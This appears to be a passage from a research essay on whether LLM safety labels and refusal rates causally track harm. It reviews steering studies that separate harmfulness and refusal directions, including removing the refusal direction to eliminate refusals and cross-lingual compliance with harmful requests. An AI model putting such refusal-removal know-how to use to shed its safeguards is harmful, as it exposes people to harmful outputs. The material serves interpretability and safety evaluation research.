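Suppose a model writes only firm refusals, which are followed by further harm 5% of the time, and complete harmful answers, which are followed by further harm 70% of the time, as in the earlier table. Each class contains one kind of reply, so the labels are lumpable over everything the model writes. If a moderator deletes the crucial step from a harmful answer, its label becomes benign, but the chance of harm in the next reply is 60%, not the 5% that follows a refusal. The labels therefore predict further harm as well as the full text does in unedited conversations, but give the wrong prediction after this edit.

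The filter with one stock refusal is the opposite case. Its intervention has a definite effect, but the model's own benign replies carry risks of 5%, 35% and 60%, so the labels are not lumpable.

The gap between the conditions narrows if the evaluator counts the edited texts among the microstates. Lumpability then guarantees the same chance of harm wherever in the benign class an edit puts the conversation. Showing that lumpability holds for the edited texts takes experiments, because ordinary transcripts contain few of them. Even *Old Habits Die Hard*, which compared answers to the same question after different labels, used earlier replies that the model had written itself, so whatever led to those replies could also have influenced the next one.

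### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Many evaluations count refusals as a proxy for safety. Researchers can test this proxy inside an open model by changing its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They subtract the average hidden state for one kind of prompt from the average for another to get a direction. They then add this direction to the hidden state while the model runs, which is called steering, to see what effect it has.

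*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens between them close the user's turn. Removing those tokens could make a model stop refusing the same request, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens.

They sorted instructions by harmfulness and by whether the model refused them. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The hidden states thus reflected harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

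Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each instruction. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so calling a request harmful now meant using a word of acceptance.

| Request | Usual answer | Steered by harmfulness | Steered towards refusal |
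|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (harmfulness added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (harmfulness subtracted) | No |

The second row is more informative about refusal. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a harmful request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the answer for a harmless request. A direction that represented harmfulness should have kept the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to make refusing words more likely, whatever they mean in context. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although it doesn't show that either one captures everything the model computes about harm.

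Refusal therefore has the same problem as total cholesterol, because the effect of changing it depends on how it is changed. A developer could raise the refusal rate by strengthening the model's signal of harmfulness or by making refusing words more likely. The rate might be the same in both cases, but the model would answer questions about harm differently. A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that encoding a prompt could damage the model's representation of harm or only stop the model from acting on it. A developer can't tell these apart from the refusal rate, but they need different fixes. A damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an unused one calls for repairing the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

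### Replications in 2026

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied other models and found the separation in five model families, but not at every depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. A measurement at a single layer could therefore miss the difference.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, to find out why a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in another language. The model's harm direction was nearly the same across languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. But it was almost perpendicular to the change in hidden state that accompanied refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer.

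Perpendicular directions can still be causally linked. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously accepted, and only 4% of the benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. They also increased refusals without changing the harm signal, by halving the output of an attention component in the last layer that opposed refusal. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted. Similar increases in refusal can therefore come from quite different changes to the model, though the 65% and 54% figures come from different sets of prompts and don't show which method is stronger.

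*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a mixed replication of Zhao and colleagues' result. In GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine between the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the later refusal direction was 0.16. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, it was 0.98, partly because they were built from overlapping sets of prompts. The inversion test worked in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering by harmfulness flipped 33% of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering initially flipped 23% of answers, but this did not hold up in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal size. In that test, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues' causal result therefore has weaker support than their finding that the directions differ.

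Removing refusal also had different side effects in different models. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction in OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments only fell from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. One likely reason is that refusal depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3 but draws on moral content more broadly in Llama. A developer who has measured the effect of changing refusals in one model can't assume the effect will be the same in another.

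*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* also found separate harm and refusal directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Steering along the harm direction changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering reduced the model's abilities. The refusal direction best separated refused from accepted prompts, but it worked poorly for steering because it made the model deliberate endlessly.

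### When the map is too flexible

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if a suitable map exists between them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, some map will match almost any neural network to any algorithm. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every possible output.

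The test used interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed simple algorithm predicts. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible map, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of tests, as did some small trained models that couldn't do the task. A perfect score was therefore no evidence that the network used the algorithm.

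Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but a linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that choosing a map is part of deciding which operations on the network can count as evidence for an abstraction. It adds that small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, but that nobody has found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. They also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The map's complexity is therefore informative, and researchers should report it along with the score.

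The objection is weaker against labels on text. HarmBench's rules for labeling replies, for example, are set before anyone runs an intervention. The objection would apply to an evaluator who changed the rules after seeing the results, until every reply labeled benign happened to lead to little harm. Zhao and colleagues' directions fall between these cases. Each is a difference between two averages, which leaves little room for fitting, but a researcher still chooses the layer and the token, so the directions need to be tested on new prompts and against random directions.

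### Which edits count as changing the label

A causal claim also depends on which real actions count as the intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with an invented dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts what Omar will see if he intervenes on B. She rejects his first two attempts as faulty interventions and accepts the third, which matches her prediction.

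Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results fit the causal model's own definition of one, no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data. They also prove that several reasonable-sounding requirements for linking actions to interventions lead to this circularity when combined, so a researcher has to give up at least one to avoid it.

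The same argument can protect a safety label from contrary evidence. Suppose a developer predicts that making replies benign will reduce later harm. An evaluator deletes the crucial step from a harmful answer and finds that the harm continues, and the developer objects that the edited reply "was not really benign". This may be a fair criticism of the judge, but the later harm can't be the reason for it. The developer should list the permitted edits in advance, and the judge should label the edited replies without seeing the rest of the conversation.

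### How far to trust measures of causal abstraction

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing measures can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. They tried more than thirty measures, including accuracy on ordinary data, agreement about which inputs matter, and measures of shared information.

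Measures reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones only if they used interventions and also tested the variables the explanation left out. An explanation that ignores a variable implies that changing that variable makes no difference. Méloux and colleagues include this check in a new measure, the causal abstraction error, which compares the two sides of the matching requirement over a sample of interventions. It passed every test in all ten systems, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

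This is strong evidence against using forecasting accuracy to validate a causal claim, but weaker evidence that the new measure would work for a language model's safety labels. Méloux and colleagues wrote the correct maps by hand and chose systems whose explanations experts agree on, but there is no agreed explanation of how a harmful reply affects the rest of a conversation. A random sample of 30 edits would also have a 21% chance of missing a kind of edit that makes up 5% of the total.

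An evaluator can still apply the method directly by taking conversations at the point of a harmful reply, inserting several kinds of benign reply into copies of each, and continuing every copy under the same rule for the user's messages. They should also keep the label fixed while varying features that don't determine it, such as length, tone and stored permissions. Distinguishing a 20% chance of later harm from a 30% chance takes about 290 independent continuations of each kind, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
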